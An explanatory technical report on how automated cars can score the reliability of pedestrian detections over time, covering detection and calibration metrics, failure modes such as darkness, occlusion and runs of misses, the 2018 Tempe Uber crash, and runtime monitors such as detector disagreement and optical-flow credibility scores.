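# Scoring the Reliability of Pedestrian Detection Over Time and Using the Score to Keep a Safe Distance

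## What does it mean for a car to trust a pedestrian detection?

In an automated car, one set of programs turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of the people and vehicles nearby, and another chooses a path and operates the steering and brakes. Engineers call the first part perception and the second planning and control. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) treats perception as a form of measurement. The output of perception is an estimate of the true state of the street, and a safety engineer has to set bounds on how uncertain that estimate may be in each driving situation. Pedestrians make this hard because, besides making small measurement errors, a perception system can mistake a lamp post for a person or miss a person entirely.

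Here, a car's trust in a pedestrian detection means how much its planning and control software may rely on that detection.

### From the sensor to the brake

Suppose a woman steps off a kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. The car could detect her with a camera, radar or lidar. A camera records enough detail to tell a person from a post, but a single camera measures distance only indirectly. Radar and lidar measure distance from the echoes of radio waves and laser pulses, but they record much less detail about what the object is. Developers usually combine these sensors.

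The detector then processes one frame at a time, where a frame is one camera image or one lidar sweep. It is normally a neural network, a program that engineers fit to many labelled examples. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* explains that the network outputs a box that marks the object's position, a category such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence, which measures how likely the category is to be correct. These three outputs for one object in one frame make up a detection. For the woman at the kerb, the detection might be a box on the right of the image, the category "pedestrian" and a confidence of 0.83.

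A tracker then links detections of the same object across frames into a track. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) uses a simple version, which matches each track to the nearest unclaimed detection of the same class within a radius that grows with the time since the last sighting. A track ends after more than two keyframes (the selected frames on which the tracker runs) in a row without a match. If the detector finds the woman in keyframes 1, 2 and 3, misses her in 4 and finds her again in 5, the tracker produces one track with no detection in keyframe 4. The track also gives her speed and direction, which a single image does not.

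The planner works from the output of perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes this output as typically a world model containing a list of objects, one for each road user. The planner forecasts where the woman will be over the next few seconds and picks a trajectory, and the controller converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands. In this arrangement, neither the planner nor the controller uses the image, so if she is missing from the list, nothing prompts the car to brake for her. Engineers describe pedestrian detection used this way as being "in the safety-critical path". AITHENA's *Trustworthy Perception Systems for CCAM*, which describes work in a European research project, sets this use as its goal.

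### Counting errors

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by human labellers. The two rarely match exactly, so testers compute the intersection over union, which is the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, accept a match when this ratio exceeds 0.5. Suppose the woman's true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall. A reported box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the left, shares 4,000 of 6,000 pixels, a ratio of 0.67, and counts as correct. At 20 pixels too far, the ratio drops to 0.43 and the tester counts two errors, a miss (a real pedestrian the detector did not report) and a false detection (a reported pedestrian who is not there).

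This way of counting is crude because there was someone close to the box. Feifel and colleagues therefore separate badly placed or badly sized boxes from "ghost detections", which are unrelated to any pedestrian and which they consider far more disruptive to driving.

Recall and precision summarise the counts. If 100 pedestrians appear in the test images and 45 of the detector's 60 boxes match one, recall is 45/100 = 0.45 and precision is 45/60 = 0.75. Each missed pedestrian lowers recall, and each false detection lowers precision. Discarding boxes below a chosen confidence can raise precision but lower recall. For example, a higher threshold might leave 40 boxes with 35 matches, which raises precision to 0.88 and lowers recall to 0.35.

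Current detectors do not detect people well by this measure. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five on people in clear daylight, reached a recall of 0.55 and a precision of 0.75 in that setting. At night its precision was almost unchanged at 0.74, but its recall fell to 0.36. Fraunhofer gives a pedestrian detection rate above 99 percent as an example of the usual safety expectation. The gap is very large, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the detector. Ordinary recall counts a distant figure on the pavement as much as someone in front of the bumper, and Feifel and colleagues argue that evaluation should concentrate on the pedestrian near the car.

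Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct detections. In the wording of the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector is calibrated when a prediction with score 0.8 is correct about 80% of the time. Mahin and colleagues measure the departure from this ideal with the expected calibration error. They sort the N detections into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin B<sub>m</sub>, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

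$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\right|$$

Say a detector produces 60 detections with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are correct, and 40 with an average confidence of 0.5, of which 20 are correct. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second is off by 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A detector can have a low calibration error and still miss many pedestrians. Over all four object classes in the test, YOLO11m's calibration error fell from 0.021 in clear daylight to 0.014 at night, while its recall on people dropped by a third. This can happen because the error is calculated only over detections, so missed pedestrians don't count. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also notes that misses have no associated confidence, and it lists large numbers of boxes with confidence near zero as another weakness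 of the measure. Some other designs are poorly calibrated even by this measure. The error rose from 0.20 by day to 0.26 at night for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, and from 0.44 to 0.58 for DETR, which uses the transformer architecture.

Correcting a detector's confidence scores afterwards can make the scores more reliable, but it doesn't improve the detections themselves. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment on foggy street scenes in which such a correction improved calibration, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

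### Existence, class and position

A car that trusts a pedestrian detection assumes that something is there, that it is a pedestrian, and that it is at the detected position. Hoss and colleagues list an uncertainty for each assumption, and broaden the third from position to the object's whole state, including its speed. Their examples are a road user the system does not detect, a pedestrian it classifies as a cyclist, and a road user whose speed it underestimates.

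A detection can be right that something is there but wrong about what it is and where it will go. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away, and tracked her until the crash. But the system classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. Class matters to a planner because people, bicycles and cars move differently.

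Her case was also awkward to classify. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. Someone walking beside a bicycle fits this definition, but Czarnecki and Salay warn that labellers may interpret a concept differently, and a network learns from their labels.

The position can be wrong even when the other two claims are correct. A camera mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, records the feet of a pedestrian 40 metres away 37.5 pixels below the horizon. The distance is calculated as 1.5 × 1,000 / 37.5 = 40 metres. If the lower edge of the box is 5 pixels too high, the same formula gives 46 metres. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is about 42 pixels tall in the image at that range, so the faulty box still overlaps the true one with a ratio of 0.88. A tester would count the detection as correct,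 but a car relying on this camera alone would place the pedestrian 6 metres too far away. Lidar or radar can correct the error if the software matches the right echo to the right box.

A single confidence number does not show which of these claims is doubtful. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of person detection in infrared images, notes that a detector's confidence is entangled with how accurately it locates the person. Suppose one detection has a 95% chance that something is there, a 90% chance that, if so, it is a pedestrian, and an 80% chance that the position is then close enough. The chance that all three hold is about 68%. A second detection with chances of 72%, 97% and 98% gives the same result. In the first case, a person is probably there and the car should allow for some error in the reported position, while in the second the main doubt is whether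 anything is there.

Some systems report the parts separately. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) covers detectors that give a probability for the class and a confidence interval for the box. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) distinguishes uncertainty about where road users are, what they will do next and whether they exist, and presents a planner built around uncertainty about existence.

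### Four uses of the word "trust"

Researchers have used "trust" for the relation between a car and a pedestrian at the kerb who is looking at her phone, between a car and a van further ahead that transmits a message saying the road is clear, and between a car and its nervous passenger. They have also used it for a car's reliance on its own detector.

A passenger's trust in the car is a psychological state. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) belongs to a line of work on estimating what a driver thinks of the automation. This trust has little to do with whether the detector works, since a passenger may feel calm even when the detector is bad. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for systems with AI components, therefore computes one score from human signals and another from technical evidence about the machine, then compares them to find people who trust the system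 too much or too little.

A car's trust in a pedestrian concerns her behaviour. In *Trust-aware Safe Control for Autonomous Navigation*, Ejaz and Inoue (2023) score how attentive a pedestrian appears, based on phone use, eye contact and steadiness of posture, and a controller acts on the score. A woman looking at her phone would score low even if every detection of her were perfect. In scoring her, they assume that she is there and that the box is in the right place.

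Trust in another vehicle is trust in its honesty or competence. In *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), a car checks other cars' reports against its own perception. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) scores the senders of shared sensor data and flags those below a threshold. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) addresses which car's perception should prevail when several disagree about whether a pedestrian is on a crossing.

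This report is about the car's trust in its own detections. A low score means that the bounding box may be empty, mislabelled or in the wrong place, regardless of what the pedestrian is doing. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, uses "trust" in a similar way. It defines trust as one minus the estimated probability of an accident and treats it as an internal variable of the machine, but applies it to the robot's operation as a whole rather than to single detections.

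The work on attentive pedestrians offers a way to carry a score from frame to frame and pass it to a controller, and the work on vehicle networks offers ways to weigh agreement against disagreement. The vehicle-network methods are harder to apply to a car's own detections. A car can check another vehicle's message against its own sensors, but it has no labels while driving to show whether its own detection was right. It has to rely on substitutes, such as a second sensor or the consistency of the track, which can also be wrong.

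### Why one frame is not enough

Suppose the detector's confidence for the woman over five frames is 0.81, 0.78, 0.34, no detection, and 0.77. At ten frames per second, this takes half a second, in which the car travels 7 metres. A controller that braked only when the confidence was above 0.5 would brake, release the brake and brake again, although nothing on the road had changed.

The empty frame is the worst of the five because it comes with no confidence score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) observes that object detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied, so there is nothing to recalibrate. The detector's output for that frame is the same as for an empty road, and the car can tell that something is wrong only by remembering the earlier detections.

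Better calibration would not be enough either, because a perfectly calibrated 0.9 is still wrong one time in ten. Combining frames helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, the chance that ten detections in a row at 0.9 are all wrong would be one in ten billion. But consecutive frames share the same low sun and the same advertising poster with a life-size person on it, and a network that mistakes the poster for a pedestrian once will probably do so again. Missed detections repeat too, as when a parked van hides the same pedestrian in frame after frame.

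The timing of a confident detection also matters. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan et al., 2026) judges a group of detectors by whether their average confidence is above a threshold while the car is still further away than its stopping distance. The tests used stop signs, not pedestrians, and measured the strength and agreement of the detectors' outputs. The criterion carries over to pedestrians easily enough, because high confidence that arrives after the last chance to brake is of no use to the controller.

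These problems are the reason to use a trust score, a number between 0 and 1 that the car updates over time to express how far it may rely on a detection, a track or the detector as a whole. Ejaz and Inoue note that most image classifiers treat each picture independently, and that a score aggregated over a series of pictures is less easily affected by small disturbances. *RCT-AD* (2026) concerns driving systems that learn every step from sensor data to trajectory. In these systems, earlier frames help when the current view is incomplete or ambiguous, but most methods concentrate on how to add history and do not always consider how reliable each observation was, so a blurred frame can contaminate the memory. A useful trust score would have to give that frame less weight. Research on this is at an early stage. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors sequences of a lidar detector's internal signals for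 signs of missed objects, is to its authors' knowledge the first study of its kind.

Basing the score on past frames has drawbacks. A track with fifty good frames may keep a high score briefly after the detector begins to fail, and heavier smoothing prolongs the delay. A child who runs out from behind a parked van has no history, so the score starts from whatever value the designer chose. The score also cannot help with a pedestrian the detector has never reported, because there is no track to score.

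## How do pedestrian detectors fail, and how do the failures unfold over time?

Pedestrian detectors miss more people at long range, in the dark and behind obstacles. These conditions usually last for many frames, so the misses tend to come one after another. Researchers have measured the errors by running detectors on labelled recordings and by driving finished cars at dummies. These tests measure how reliable the car's perception or braking is, but they do not produce a trust score while the car drives.

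### Distance, rain and darkness

As a pedestrian gets further away, a detector's confidence usually falls and fluctuates more. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, combine both effects in one measure, the farthest distance at which a detector is still reliable. For each image, they multiply the detector's confidence by the intersection over union of the reported and true boxes. A detection with a confidence of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.75 scores 0.6. They fit a smooth curve through the scores to estimate the average at each distance, and use a statistical test to find the distances at which the spread of the scores changes. Between those distances they treat the spread as constant. They then assume that the score y<sub>i</sub> at distance x<sub>i</sub> follows a normal distribution, and define the perception characteristics distance as

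$$PCD = \max\{x_i \mid P(y_i > y^{thres}) > p^{thres}\}$$

Here y<sup>thres</sup> is the lowest acceptable score and p<sup>thres</sup> is the required chance of exceeding it. Suppose two detectors average a score of 0.5 at 30 metres, one with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other with 0.2. The steadier detector has a 98% chance of scoring above a threshold of 0.4, and the other has a 69% chance. If the required chance is 90%, only the steadier detector is reliable at 30 metres. Because the result depends on the two thresholds, Jiang and colleagues also average the distance over many combinations of them.

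They tested the measure on SensorRainFall, a set of 1,231 images from a car on a Virginia test road with artificial rain. The targets were a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian, one lane to the side of the test car's path and 4 to 250 metres away. Jiang and colleagues ran five existing detectors without training them further on these images. The average reliable distances for the dummy, in metres, were:

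| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night with streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| DyHead | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| GLIP | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |

The same detectors picked up the red car at average distances of 60 to 105 metres in clear daylight. Rain in daylight shortened the distance at which four of the five detected the dummy, and darkness shortened it further for most of them. Streetlights made all five worse at detecting the dummy but made four of them better at detecting the car. The test used only one dummy on one stretch of road, so the streetlight result could be due to where the lights stood.

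These distances are short compared with what a car needs to stop. Feifel and colleagues calculate 22 metres for emergency braking at 30 km/h, assuming 0.4 seconds of processing time and a slippery road. The same formula gives 45 metres at 50 km/h. The comparison is a little harsh on the detectors, because the averages in the table include very strict thresholds, and a detector will often report the dummy with low confidence from further away. For emergency braking, Jiang and colleagues recommend low thresholds, because an early detection is more useful than a late one even if it is less certain.

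The dummy wore a plastic poncho to protect it from the rain, and pilot tests showed that the poncho made it easier to see. The amount of rain is unclear because the main text gives 64 mm per hour and the supplement gives 20 and 40. The measure uses raw confidence, so a detector that is overconfident everywhere gets a longer distance without finding the pedestrian any more often. Comparing one detector across weather conditions is therefore more reliable than ranking the five detectors against each other.

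### Hidden and small pedestrians

Occlusion, where something blocks part of the pedestrian from view, has a larger effect than most differences between detectors. In 2022, Feifel and colleagues collected the log-average miss rates of ten published detectors on CityPersons, a set of labelled street images. This metric averages the share of missed pedestrians over nine confidence thresholds, from strict (about one false detection per hundred images) to loose (about one per image). The reported rates were 5.8% to 7.3% for pedestrians who were at least 90% visible and 32.6% to 53.3% for those less than 65% visible.

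Lidar detectors have similar trouble. *TRIM* lists sparse sensor returns, bad weather and complex occlusion among the conditions in which they miss people.

Detectors also do worse on pedestrians who appear small in the image, although a test with a single dummy can't separate size from distance. In clear daylight, GLIP's average precision (a summary of precision and recall, where 1 is best) on the SensorRainFall dummy was 0.98 when the dummy appeared medium-sized and 0.07 when it appeared small. Feifel and colleagues measured the effect with 44 detectors they trained, 11 for each of four network designs. They split clearly visible pedestrians into a foreground group, at least about 190 pixels tall and so within the 22 metres, and a background group. Average miss rates were 3.8% to 5.2% in the foreground and 9.0% to 12.4% in the background.

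The usual benchmark score combines these groups and depends mostly on small background figures. One of the four designs, FPN-ResNet-50, came last on the usual score but second on foreground pedestrians. The foreground results overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but a developer who chose by the usual score could easily reject a detector that works well at short range.

### Finished cars at night

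Many cars already on sale brake automatically for pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that tests and rates cars, found that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes of all severities by 27%. On dark roads, however, the effect is negligible, according to the institute's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*. In the first IIHS night test, reported in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), only 4 of 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half received a basic rating or no credit.

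In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing, varying the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The collision rate over all 167 trials was 59%.

Reflective strips on the limbs and joints help human drivers recognise a moving person, but they hindered the Honda and the Mazda, which did not slow at all when the dummy wore them. When the dummy wore black, the Mazda's average speed reduction rose from 30% without street lighting to 84% at 20 lux, the level that US guidance recommends at crossings. The extra light made little difference when the dummy wore white.

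These trials tested the whole system, from sensor to brake. When a car failed to slow, the detector may have missed the dummy, or the braking software may not have braked even though the dummy was detected. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the systems interpreted the strips as separate pieces rather than as a complete human form. If so, the detector would probably repeat the mistake throughout the approach, because the clothing does not change from frame to frame.

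### Misses in a row

Other causes of misses also persist. A man bending over a pushchair may hold that unusual posture for a second or more, and a detector that misses him once will probably keep missing him. The same is true of someone behind a parked van.

At the same overall miss rate, a crash can be far more likely when misses come in runs than when they are independent. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car, in which the tracker drops the object after 9 misses in a row and 5 more lead to a crash. If a detector misses an object in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of 14 in a row from a given frame is 0.1<sup>14</sup>, or one in 100 trillion. If 90% of misses are followed by another miss, the overall miss rate can still be 10%, but the chance of 14 in a row is 0.1 × 0.9<sup>13</sup>, or about 2.5%.

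Average precision can't distinguish these two detectors. To calculate it, testers pool the detections from all images, rank them by confidence and average the precision as recall increases, so the order of the frames has no effect. If a detector misses the woman at the kerb in 10 frames out of 100, its recall is 0.9 whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. At 10 frames per second and 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres during 10 consecutive misses.

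Average precision also doesn't show the distance at which a detector fails. On the rainy-night recordings of the dummy, GLIP and Grounding DINO both had an average precision of 0.19 at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, but their average reliable distances were 24.2 and 14.1 metres. Even the perception characteristics distance does not measure runs of misses, because Jiang and colleagues model deviations from the average curve as independent errors.

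A common tracking score, multiple-object tracking accuracy, has a similar weakness. It adds up misses, false detections and identity mix-ups over all frames and compares the sum with the number of real objects. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) criticise such scores for ignoring how late an object is detected and how relevant it is. Their alternative considers detection time and estimates how much harm a collision with a missed object would cause. If the collision would probably be fatal, the missed object receives a factor of zero, the worst possible.

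A controller can make a detection gap worse by the way it reacts when the object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway. When the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, collisions occurred in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braking started 0.6 seconds late on average. The shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds.

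The same thing can happen with a pedestrian. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tested Apollo, an open-source driving system, in simulation. In one run, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned around him, then lost him for a few frames and planned a new path as if he were not there. By the time it detected him again, it was too late to avoid him. This single simulated run shows how the failure can occur, but not how often.

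### Misses in dangerous encounters

How much a run of misses matters depends on where the pedestrian is. If the pedestrian is standing in the car's lane 40 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 14 metres per second, it must decelerate at 14² / (2 × 40) = 2.5 m/s² to stop in time, which is moderate braking. After one second of misses, it needs 3.8 m/s². After two seconds, it is 12 metres away and needs 8.2 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. Two seconds of misses would hardly matter if the pedestrian were 150 metres away.

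In *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022) combined detection errors with time to collision, the time left before the car and the pedestrian could meet. They allowed for uncertainty in how people move and took the worst case. On Argoverse, a collection of recordings from test cars, the detector failed in some potentially dangerous encounters, and some of these failures remained after a tracker had processed the detections. Two networks with similar detection scores differed significantly in their number of critical scenarios.

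A follow-up, *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024), selected 142 pedestrian tracks from the same recordings. In 17 of them (12%), the detector missed the pedestrian completely or drew a box with an overlap below 0.5 in a critical scenario. The selection depended on time to collision, so this is not an error rate for ordinary driving. The earlier method had yielded only 32 tracks, partly because one set of labels gave a pedestrian a new identity after a full occlusion. Splitting a track at the occlusion hides the kind of gap in detection that the test should measure.

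*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates a missed object by the hardest braking it would require, much as in the example above, and by the sideways acceleration needed to steer around it. On two large collections of driving recordings, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. Most errors in an average score may therefore be fairly harmless, and a detector's average can improve without any reduction in dangerous errors. Kaul and colleagues recommend their ratings for finding errors worth examining, but not as a substitute for tests in which the car reacts to its own mistakes.

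### The Tempe crash

The 2018 crash in Tempe did not involve a run of misses. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crossing, and the Uber test car was travelling at about 72 km/h. The NTSB reconstructed what the software recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
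| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used an object's class and past positions to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the object's tracking history, including the evidence that Herzberg was moving sideways. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that she would continue along the left lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian,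 which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the pedestrian, whom it mistook for a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The system now detected an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. But Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning when this second began.

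When the second was over, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator had been watching a television show on her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and she braked after the impact.

If the software had made a correct prediction earlier, the car could have stopped easily. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second, so a constant deceleration of 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. At 1.2 seconds, about 22 metres remained, and stopping would have required 8.4 m/s², which is above the software's limit.

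Perception was only part of the failure. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In a simulation by Volvo with ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

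Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even when that can't prevent a crash. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, though this is Uber's own estimate for a crash it had already studied.

The crash also shows that a trust score needs to measure more than whether a pedestrian is detected. A score that only counted frames with a detection would have been high for Herzberg, because the system tracked her until the impact. The warning sign was that her classification kept changing. But lowering the score with each change would not have helped if the car had responded to a low score by ignoring her.

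### Braking for objects that are not there

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second suppression because of false alarms, in which the system identified a hazard that did not exist and might brake or swerve violently. At its speed in Tempe, the car travelled about 19 metres in that second.

Unnecessary braking carries its own risk, since the driver behind may not expect it. The NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents with Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count does not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking, and drivers also run into cars that have stopped for good reason. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* documents a clear case of unnecessary braking in the simulated tests of Apollo, where the car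 stopped for an obstacle that was not there.

The duration of a false detection matters as much as the duration of a miss. Kaul and colleagues rate persistent false detections by the total speed the car would lose. If a car brakes at 4 m/s² for a false detection that lasts half a second, the car loses 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h. If the false detection lasts three seconds, the car loses 12 m/s, or about 43 km/h, which almost stops a car travelling at 50 km/h.

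Raising the confidence threshold removes false detections but causes more misses. Feifel and colleagues therefore propose finding the highest threshold that minimizes missed foreground pedestrians, ideally to zero, and then counting the ghost detections that remain. They evaluate single images, but a car can also wait several frames before it brakes. Waiting removes false detections that last only a frame or two, but it delays braking for a real pedestrian by the same number of frames, and it doesn't help when the detector mistakes a poster for a person in every frame.

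## What signs show, while driving, that a detection is unreliable?

A car on the road has no labels to check its detections against, so it needs indirect evidence that a detection is wrong or missing. A runtime monitor is a separate component that gathers this evidence while the car drives and flags likely errors. The evidence can come from the detector's confidence, other detectors, movement in the images, signals inside the detector's network, or the weather and light.

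Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of real errors that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of error-free cases that it flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with an error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

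All the studies below measure the reliability of a car's own perception or planning software, though several tested it on objects other than pedestrians.

### The detector's own confidence

The easiest sign to obtain is the confidence that comes with each detection. Many networks compute it with a softmax, a formula that rescales the raw scores for the possible classes so that they add up to 1. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that the softmax only normalises scores and often gives overconfident predictions. If detections with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 80% of the time, an engineer can partly correct the overconfidence by programming the car to replace 0.9 with 0.8. The car can then treat every detection with a confidence below a chosen value as doubtful.

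Calibrated confidence can reveal false detections and doubtful classes, as long as the street resembles the calibration images. It can't directly reveal a missed object, which has no confidence score. The frame's other detections might hint at a miss, but simply checking their highest confidence doesn't work. In *TRIM*, a study of missed objects in lidar data, a baseline that treated a frame as risky when its highest confidence was low had an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing. It flagged 98.4% of the frames with a miss, but also 99.0% of the frames without one. This is probably because frames with a miss contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence. Calibration would not help, because it normally leaves the frames in the same order.

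A monitor that learns from all the confidence scores in a frame does better. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained one as a baseline for two camera detectors, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.85, so the scores contain some information about missed objects.

### Disagreement between detectors

A car can also run several detectors on the same image and measure how much they disagree. Vassilev and colleagues did this with five detectors and a stop sign. They set any confidence below 0.20 to zero, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five values. If three detectors report the sign with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 and the other two don't report it, the mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.42. A large standard deviation is a sign that some detectors are wrong. Some may have missed a real object, or one may have reported an object that isn't there.

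Most of the tests took place in a driving simulator, with 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction in the first round and 1,056 in the second. The car approached at 48 km/h and needed about 25.6 metres to stop. The detectors disagreed most in thick fog and low light.

In one run, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign in clear weather. The mean was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed the required 0.75 only about 13.5 metres from the sign. The standard deviation was large only between about 25 and 10 metres, when it was too late for the car to stop. Further away, the detectors agreed with each other because hardly any of them reported the sign, even though it was there.

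Another run shows the same weakness more directly. Vassilev and colleagues altered the colour, texture and contrast of the sign. The five detectors' mean confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car came within 32 metres, and the standard deviation also shrank because their scores were all low. They had all been trained on the same image dataset, COCO, which may make shared errors more likely. Vassilev and colleagues used disagreement to compare driving conditions, not to trigger an alarm in each frame, so their results don't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

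Running five networks also takes a lot of computation. A less demanding alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. According to Ferreira and colleagues, approximations of this kind are still either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

### A gap in a run of boxes

If the detector draws a box around a pedestrian in several frames but not in the next, either something has hidden the pedestrian, the pedestrian has left the camera's view, or the detector has missed them. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* introduces a score called c-flow for judging such gaps. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved between two consecutive images.

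The calculation covers the current image and the five before it. For each image, the software takes the median horizontal flow inside the pedestrian's box. It then fits a straight line through these values, on the assumption that a pedestrian's apparent movement changes steadily, and adds up the sizes of the deviations from the line to get an error ε. If the flow in the woman's box is 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 pixels, the line fits perfectly and ε is 0. If a van moves in front of her and the last value drops to 2, ε rises to 10 pixels.

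A box also contains more of the picture as it grows, which changes the flow. The formula therefore includes Δd, the change in the box's diagonal since the previous image:

$$c\text{-}flow = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\Delta d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The sigmoid converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The score is meant to be near 1 for a correct detection and near 0 for a probable miss. Whether it is depends on how the software normalises Δd and ε beforehand, because with a plain sigmoid a large ε alone would give a score near 0.5.

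When the detector reports no box, the software estimates where the box would have been, provided there were at least two detections in the previous five frames. It extends the path of the box's upper left corner, the corner most likely to stay visible, and keeps the last width and height. If the corner has been moving right by 4 pixels per frame, the estimated box is another 4 pixels to the right. The software then measures the flow inside the estimated box.

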